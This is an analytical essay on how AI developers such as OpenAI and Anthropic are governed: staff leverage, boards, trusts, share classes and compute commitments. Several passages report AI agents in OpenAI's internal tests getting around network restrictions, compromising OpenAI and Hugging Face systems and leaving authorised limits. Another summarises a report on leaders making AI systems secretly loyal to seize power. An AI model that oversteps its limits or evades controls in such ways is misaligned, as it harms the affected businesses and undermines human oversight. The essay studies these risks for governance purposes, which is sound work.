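Like the banks, AI developers need outside capital, and training a model turns its makers' skill into something a company can own. But a model may fall behind its competitors in months, while a formula for pricing options can stay useful for decades. In 2026 Anthropic went through four versions of its Opus model, from 4.7 to 5.5. Thezvi thinks that users' dislike of the first three contributed to slower growth in the third quarter. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can also leave at any time.

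Research skill also remains partly tacit. An experienced researcher may be good at judging which small experiments will work at a much larger scale without being able to explain how. Developers have competed hard for such people. Sam Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description of the offers. Even much smaller bonuses would suggest these researchers were hard to replace at the time.

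The best evidence that this is changing comes from the developers themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In a September post, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

These figures call for caution. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Writing most of the code is also different from deciding what to build. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result too, since its listing documents, as thezvi reads them, present "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI) as its core business plan. Most importantly, the figures describe research done while staff are present, and much less of it might continue after they leave.

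### An invented example: the researchers walk out

Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a month after the cost of serving customers but before the cost of research. On 1 January, all its researchers walk out over a planned release, but the engineers who run the service stay. A new model was due on 1 July, and customers are happy with the existing one until then, so the developer still earns $24 billion in the first six months.

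In July customers start moving to rivals with newer models. Monthly earnings fall to $3 billion in July, $2 billion in August, $1 billion in September and nothing from October. The developer earns $6 billion in the second half of the year instead of $24 billion, so the walkout has cost it $18 billion by year-end.

The eventual loss depends on how much of the research AI can do without the staff. Suppose the new model needed six more months of work at the normal pace, and research slows in proportion to the share of work left undone. If AI can do half of the research, the model takes 12 months and arrives the following January. For simplicity, this example assumes that all the customers then return at once.

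| Share of research AI can do | Months until the new model, with no new hires | Earnings lost, with no new hires | Earnings lost if the developer replaces its researchers after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never arrives | $4 billion a month, indefinitely | $42 billion |
| 25% | 24 | $66 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | 12 | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| 75% | 8 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 100% | 6 | None | None |

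A threat to leave is very strong when AI does little of the research and fairly weak when it does three-quarters of it. But Anthropic's 26% should not be applied directly to the table, because a task that Claude leads under supervision might stop if the supervisor left.

The assumption of a proportional slowdown could also be badly wrong. If a new model requires ten steps and AI can do only nine of them, the developer still can't finish it without people to do the tenth. Staff as a group might then keep their bargaining power until AI can do nearly all the steps, and lose it suddenly. In the meantime, the few people who can do the last step would have enormous leverage, and the developer could afford to pay them very large sums to stay.

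Timing gives the developer an advantage over its researchers in a dispute about safety. If the model they object to already exists, the company can release it on the day they leave and will not lose any revenue for six months. The researchers lose their salaries at once, and probably any unvested shares.

Fixed computing bills help the researchers. Suppose the developer has promised to pay $3 billion a month for research computers whether or not it uses them. Before July, it makes $1 billion a month after paying this bill, but it loses $12 billion between July and December. It could reduce the loss by using the idle computers to serve customers. Anthropic reports more demand for its models than its computing power can meet, so this might work until the models become outdated.

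### When leaders no longer need consent

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a much larger loss of leverage. People who seize power have needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough people refused. AI systems that can do these people's work could remove the need for their cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors worry that the head of an AI project could make such systems loyal to himself, perhaps without anyone else detecting it.

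This is a forecast about systems more capable and less supervised than those in use today. But even partial automation would weaken staff as a check on a developer's leaders. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, which helped Altman return as chief executive. The threat would have been weaker if AI could have continued their research. Those staff backed the chief executive against the board, so staff leverage does not always restrain the person in charge.

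Votes give employees influence for longer than the threat to resign does, because an employee can still vote after her work has become easy to replace. Employees who want a lasting say should therefore try to get voting rights written into the company's charter while they are still hard to replace. They also need to consider how the votes would work in a smaller company, because if automation cut the workforce from 5,000 people to 500 and only current employees could vote, the managers who chose which 500 to keep would in effect choose the voters.

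### Decisions that need specific control rights

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but this achieves little if only people loyal to him can access the computers that hold the weights. Control over the weights therefore requires control of the passwords and encryption keys, and a record of every copy. One safeguard would be to require that two people, at least one of whom does not report to the chief executive, approve any transfer.

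In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests data centres that keep running only while enough members of a group send regular cryptographically signed messages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Bostrom would give the signing keys to different countries, so that no single government could seize a developer's computers and use them. Trustees could hold similar keys, although a mistake could shut down services that hospitals and other customers depend on.

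A controller also needs a say before a large training run starts, because a finished model is worth stealing, the company can use it internally, and the money spent on it creates pressure to sell it. Harm can happen before release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A veto that covered only public releases would not have applied to this internal work.

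How a developer releases a model matters as much as when. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, it can't withdraw the model, but it can withdraw one that it runs only on its own computers. Trustees who have approved a hosted service should therefore get another vote before the company publishes the weights.

The company can also change a model's behaviour without releasing a new model, by rewriting its instructions or training it further. A chief executive could use this to make a model favour his own political views or obey him over the board. Directors would normally leave a change in wording to managers, but at a frontier developer they should probably approve the document that sets out the model's values and have an independent party check that the model follows it.

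### Licences and copies

Delaware law requires shareholders to approve a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, and a charter could give trustees a veto in the same words. But in a 2004 case about the newspaper company Hollinger, the state's Court of Chancery took "substantially all" to mean essentially everything. A company can give away control of a dangerous technology while disposing of far less than that, so the trustees' veto might not apply.

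Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion accepts $50 billion in cash for a non-exclusive licence that lets a competitor run its best model. A judge would struggle to call this a sale of substantially all the developer's assets, since the developer keeps its weights, customers and staff. But a second company, which the trustees do not control, can now run the model and perhaps remove its safeguards. A veto over exclusive licences would not help either, because this licence is non-exclusive.

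Copying the weights to a joint venture could have the same effect without any payment. Investors bargain for this kind of access, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology are the best-known example.

A better clause would require the trustees' consent before anyone outside the company can hold or run a copy of its most capable models, whatever the price. It would also need to cover subsidiaries and the methods used to train the models, because a competitor with those methods and enough computing power might not need the weights. The hardest exception to write is for cloud companies, which have to run the models to serve customers. The trustees could approve each host in advance and forbid it to inspect the weights or use them for itself.

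### Dependence on computing suppliers

Anthropic's listing documents disclose how much it has promised to pay for computing power. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) lists the amounts for the three largest cloud companies, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) lists the others.

| Supplier or arrangement | Amount | Terms |
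|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | The same |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029 |
| Lease for "Anthropic Direct" | $125.2 billion | Five years, excluding interest |

Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other reports give totals from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that some of these totals are based on an earlier draft and that the largest combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

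About $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would come to $67.8 billion over a year, slightly less than the amount due. Its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments could cover nearly two years of payments at that rate, so it is in no immediate danger. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

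These contracts limit what any future board can do. Suppose directors appointed by the trust wanted to delay all new models for six months. At the current rate, Anthropic would owe about $35 billion over that period. It would still need some of that capacity for existing customers, and Sean notes that it pays only as suppliers deliver. But a long pause could leave it paying for computers it didn't need while revenue fell. If the trust can veto a release but has no say over computing contracts, managers may already have made the veto too expensive to use. The trust therefore has to approve very large contracts before anyone signs them.

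Suppliers also have leverage over Anthropic even without votes, as Weiss argued about AI start-ups in general. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. The holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

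Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by building software that spreads work across four kinds of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also plans its own data centres. Under the Anthropic Direct plan, other companies would provide the buildings and power while Anthropic leased the computing capacity. Two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google, each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so cutting off its service would hurt them too. These stakes make a sudden loss of service unlikely, but they also give both companies a strong interest in Anthropic's growth and little reason to support a pause.

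### Staff committees, public councils and a golden share

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes giving staff and the public formal roles at AI companies. Committees of workers, from elite engineers to support staff, would have a say in decisions usually left to managers. A council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership, would consider the most contentious questions. It could hold a seat on the board or advise the company under a contract, and its decisions could be binding or non-binding. Separate juries of specialists would judge how serious a model's test results were.

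*Shared Code* also warns against relying too heavily on employees, who may lack the necessary information and cannot always be trusted to serve the public when a few of them stand to become rich. This warning fits the evidence from United Airlines better than the idea that staff will naturally protect outsiders does. A public council would not have the same financial conflict, but it would need time to learn about each problem, so it would be better suited to deciding which values a model should have than to judging an urgent release.

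The proposal in *Shared Code* most relevant to dangerous models is a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop specified violations of the company's mission without having to run the company or choose its directors. If the share listed forbidden actions, such as copying the weights to another firm, a court could tell fairly easily whether the company had broken the rule. *Shared Code* also suggests a purpose trust, but concedes that investors are wary of the form and that a company may have to adopt it early, before powerful people have reason to resist.

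### Ordinary investors under government rules

Bostrom would keep ordinary investor ownership and spread it across the world. One or more listed companies would develop AGI, and foreign governments, pension funds and individuals could buy shares. Some share classes could carry more votes than others. Governments would set safety rules and could block products or halt development. Bostrom regards the current system as a rough version of this model and mainly wants to make it more open.

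He argues that property rights and company law are better established than any institution people might invent for AGI, and that rival countries with a stake in a project have less reason to race against or sabotage it. He also thinks share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. He estimates a Gini index of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for an American government project, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means one person has everything. The comparison supports his point, but both distributions are extremely unequal, and a poor person harmed by a model would have almost no say under either system.

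The plan depends on governments acting in time, and Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation could not keep up if AI improved very quickly. Governments might then have to work closely with companies, for example by placing officials inside the developer, and much would depend on the judgment of a few people.

Bostrom's protections for investors could also make it harder for a government to stop a dangerous model. He suggests keeping some weights and data centres abroad to discourage a government from seizing a developer. He wants the state to be able to block a product but unable to take the company, and it may be difficult to achieve both once the weights are in several countries.

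### A named person who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues leave ownership alone and ask who can stop a decision. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

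In their plan, each important decision would have a named owner and a written record of any challenge. An independent supervisor inside the company, who would not report to the chief executive, could halt training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund for supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly.

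Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues are concerned about what they call "review debt", which builds up when a company starts its next model before it has dealt with problems in the last one. They do not claim that checking should always take less time than building. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

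A developer could begin on its own by publishing a list of who holds each power and who can override that person or body. The list would be useful under any form of ownership because it would show trustees which decisions never reach them and employees whom to warn. Publishing it would take little effort and would not require the company to slow down, which makes it easy to adopt but limits what it can achieve alone.

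The supervisor would gain the power to stop work later, through a contract and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when a stop would be expensive, because the developer can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They therefore propose that binding stops take effect only after enough developers have signed. They disclose that three of the four of them also work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives those three a stake in the idea.

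Nobody has tried the full scheme at a frontier developer, and the proposal's own example of Credit Suisse shows how it could disappoint. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and had expressed concerns for years, but did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A purpose trust could make a supervisor harder to remove if the charter required the trustees' consent to end the supervisor's contract, but the trustees and the supervisor would still have to be willing to stop a profitable model.

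## OpenAI: a nonprofit board, its employees and the 2025 restructuring

Since 2019 a nonprofit board has had the legal power to overrule the people who run OpenAI's business. The directors used that power most dramatically in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, but they backed down within five days. Agreements with two state attorneys general in 2025 spelled out the nonprofit's power to stop a release, but there is little public evidence of how it has used that power since.

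### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its independent directors held no shares in it. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, but it had no seat on the board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

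The structure also capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. A cap this high matters only if the company becomes extraordinarily profitable.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how employees moved from the nonprofit to the for-profit side and received equity there. The nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By 2023, a small board with no financial stake oversaw hundreds of employees who had a large one.

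### Five days in November 2023

- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back.
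- **Sunday 19 November.** Talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
- **Monday 20 November.** In an open letter, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700 out of roughly 770. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, was among them.
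- **Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November.** OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat.

Staff were also waiting to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, and news reports that weekend said Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned.

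These events are well documented, but the motives are mostly inferred. In the letter, employees criticised the directors' competence and didn't mention the share sale. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, some to protect their money, and some because nearly all their colleagues already had, but the list of names doesn't show how many belong in each group.

### Did the staff correct the board or defeat it?

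On one reading, employees corrected a board that had explained itself badly. The directors had removed Altman, a popular chief executive, offered staff almost no evidence, and then changed his replacement within two days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. If these findings are right, the staff did not overturn a decision to hold back a dangerous model.

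On the other reading, employees with valuable equity, helped by an outside employer, defeated a board that was doing its job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes this view and quotes a former director who said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The view also deserves serious consideration because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which would be a safety problem even if no particular product was in dispute.

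An employee about to sell $1 million of shares could lose most of that if OpenAI fell apart. Signing carried little risk for her, because Microsoft was offering her a job. She had the same financial reason to sign whether or not Altman had misled the board, so her signature is weak evidence about which side was right.

The second reading better explains why the letter worked. The directors still had their legal powers and could have stayed and let the staff leave. But the company would then have had few people left to run it, and Weiss expects public-spirited directors to give way in that situation. Threats to resign may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research. The first reading still has some merit, because a board that had shown staff its evidence might have kept enough of them to survive.

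### The exit agreements

Six months later, a dispute over OpenAI's terms for departing employees showed that a company can also use equity to keep staff quiet. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, said he had refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

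Documents that Vox published also allowed OpenAI to exclude former staff from share sales. Shareholders in a private company have almost no other way to turn shares into cash, so being excluded could cost former staff nearly as much as having their shares cancelled.

Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he had not known about the clause, although Vox found his signature on company documents containing it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns.

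The threat could work without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Suppose a departing researcher has $4 million in vested equity and thinks the company ignored a worrying test result. If she speaks publicly, she risks losing all of it, while any benefit goes mostly to strangers. She may stay silent even if she thinks the chance of losing the money is small.

This weakens Griffin's case for treating employee shareholders as a developer's best safeguard, at least where the company can cancel their shares or block a sale. A stock market listing would remove much of the company's power to block sales. Its power to cancel shares depends on the contract, so anyone who wants employee ownership to protect outsiders should read the terms that apply when people leave.

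### How the 2025 restructuring came about

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Mint. That December it proposed to make the for-profit arm a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange and spend its money on separate charitable projects.

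In the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, signatories including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The restructuring closed on 28 October, when the Delaware Department of Justice announced that the state would not object (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

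The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. The profit caps are gone.

| Holder | Approximate stake, October 2025 | Power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | All of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | None |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | None |

The Foundation appoints the directors through Class N shares, which only it holds. It will also receive additional ordinary equity if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years (Neowin, *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*). At the end of 2025, its equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

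This wealth gives the Foundation a conflict similar to the Hershey trustees'. If delaying a model reduced the value of its holdings by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $8.4 billion, more than eight times the $1 billion in grants it pledged in March 2026 for the following year.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's main commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware obtained very similar ones. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two.

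The rule does not require caution, however. A director who sincerely believes that humanity gains from getting a powerful model quickly can vote to release it. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the rule covers.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Altman was a member when OpenAI first set up the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Under the California agreement, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all its meetings.

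OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written consent before it can change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs consent to create shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for one existing class, and to make charter changes that particularly harm the Class N shares. This includes changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", wording that closes the gap the Warner case exposed. The clause on material assets is wider than the usual one about "substantially all" of a company's assets, but it may not cover a non-exclusive licence, which sells nothing outright.

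The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material reduction in its own rights. The attorney general cannot veto these changes but could use the time to go to court in San Francisco, where the courts have jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement. The agreement gives no such right to a member of the public who is worried about a model. California and OpenAI could end the agreement by mutual consent.

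### Microsoft's rights to the technology

OpenAI once promised that licences for artificial general intelligence would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not its investors. But the October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, subject to safety guardrails.

According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft also kept its rights to research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached that point, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

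These rights could limit what the Foundation can stop. If the committee halted a release at OpenAI, Microsoft might already have access to the model or the methods behind it. Depending on the details of the contract, the guardrails may prevent Microsoft from selling something OpenAI has held back. It would be much better for the committee to have this settled before a dispute arises.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

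After the restructuring, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also served on OpenAI Group's board. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both companies are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that grew out of the open letter.

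Within a year of the restructuring, California required the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director who served only on its board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not named one. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. He joined the safety committee and can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but not vote.

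If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, would need the support of four of the nine to win a vote. When the Foundation reviews a decision by OpenAI Group, most of its directors are reviewing their own work, as at the Danish savings banks.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the Foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, although his reinstatement supports Weissman's broader point. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

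Overlap does keep the Foundation informed, but Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish figures suggest that one or two shared directors may be enough for this.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, and he also sought up to $134 billion and Altman's removal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

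On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines for his three claims, which depended on when any harm to him had occurred, fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not vindicate the restructuring. It does show that when an organization's structure changes in stages over several years, as OpenAI's did, a donor who waits to see where the changes lead can easily run out of time to object. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the charity, because he owned a competitor and had once proposed taking control of OpenAI himself.

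Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. OpenAI had not announced the delays, which became public because a competitor sued. The testimony did not establish which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

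Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said the for-profit company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so his words may not reflect his view of the committee. But they fit Not For Private Gain's finding that the Foundation had hired people to make grants and had no publicly known staff to oversee the company.

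| Commitment | What was public by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee can halt releases | Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano's appointment |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No sign of dedicated oversight staff as of September |
| OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission every year | No report as of September, with the first due soon after |

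OpenAI does not appear to have changed its share classes since the restructuring, but a stock market listing could create pressure to do so. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The Foundation would keep control after a listing unless it agreed to give up its rights, but most of the people making that decision would also be directors of the company that wanted to raise the money.

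### Who paused the training in 2026?

In August 2026 OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The reasons it gave were the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the pause as the company's decision, in line with its commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety.

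In September OpenAI paused more training after an agent got around a network restriction. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No public record appears to show that the Foundation or its safety committee ordered, requested or approved any of these decisions. Kolter testified in May, so his testimony cannot refer to them.

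The committee may have been involved privately. Managers may have acted because they expected it to intervene, in which case its powers worked even though it did not use them. Or Altman and his colleagues may have thought that a pause was wise. These explanations have very different implications for a future case in which managers want to continue, and the pauses alone are not evidence for one over the others.

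The weeks before the attack are more troubling. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

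Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and tends to interpret gaps in the evidence unfavourably, but its request that OpenAI disclose what the committee knew is reasonable. Publishing the dates on which the committee received warnings would reveal little commercially sensitive information.

The committee is also too slow for some emergencies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules under which safety, security and research teams should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. A committee of part-time directors could hardly make that decision so quickly. It could check afterwards whether the teams had paused when they should have, and make sure nobody punished them for pausing.

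### Influence without votes

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They outnumbered the OpenAI staff who signed a letter in 2023, but had much less leverage over any single company. Even if they had all worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its workforce. The 2023 signatories made up more than 90% of OpenAI's workforce, had only one employer to persuade, and had another ready to hire them.

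Employees who want their company to slow down often worry that a competitor will overtake it. A letter across several firms has an advantage over a vote at one company because the competitor's employees can sign it too. But no board has to answer such a letter, and OpenAI employees' shares give them no say in choosing the directors who could act on it.

OpenAI's first pause came the month after the letter. The letter may have influenced the decision, but the company had also just discovered that its own agents had attacked another business, which would have been reason enough on its own.

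## Anthropic: a purpose trust, founder control and employee votes in one company

Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's, have a class of voting shares, but these do not let them choose directors. A purpose trust can appoint most of the board, and the seven co-founders together control nearly all other shareholder votes. The trust could in principle replace the people who run the company, but it took almost three years to fill a majority of the board seats and lost that majority within weeks.

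### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic, founded in 2021, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Releasing a dangerous model would be one such decision.

The trust is a Delaware purpose trust with seats for five trustees experienced in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its rules are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust agreement may contain further rules about who can serve, but Anthropic had not published it by early October 2026.

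The trust's power comes from Class T shares, which Anthropic created at the end of a funding round in 2023. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the arrangement, write that this power would grow in stages. The trustees could first choose one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic reaching fundraising milestones. This presumably reassured early investors, who could see how the trustees behaved before the trust controlled the board.

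The trustees also receive advance notice of some important decisions. Loops gives two examples: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares.

Advance notice is weaker than a veto, though. Suppose the trustees learn ten days ahead that Anthropic plans to copy a model to another company's computers. If the directors they appointed object, those directors can vote the plan down. If the directors approve, the trustees have only those ten days to persuade or replace them, because a new board can't get the weights back once the other company has them.

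### How slowly the trust appointed directors

The trust's first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and then Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026. His appointment gave the trust four of the board's seven seats.

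The trust could probably have had its majority sooner. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about past versions of the company's charter, reports that one trigger for expanding the trust's powers was a board finding that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. A reader's comment on the post puts the amount raised by November 2024 at $13.7 billion. Because the board had to make a formal finding, the trust's rights may have taken effect some time after Anthropic reached $6 billion.

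Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, so for at least four months the board had three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter as amended in September, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest on the matter. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model that autumn and the other three had opposed them, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote.

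The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time, because a weak director would do lasting damage and the board may rarely divide along these lines. But the power to appoint a majority is the trust's main source of influence, and it has no effect while a seat is empty.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) submitted its first confidential draft of the listing documents on 1 June. That draft gave the founders no special share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven drafts. A later draft added one, called Class F. Founder control was therefore a recent addition to a company that had relied mainly on its trust.

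| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general votes | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
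| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

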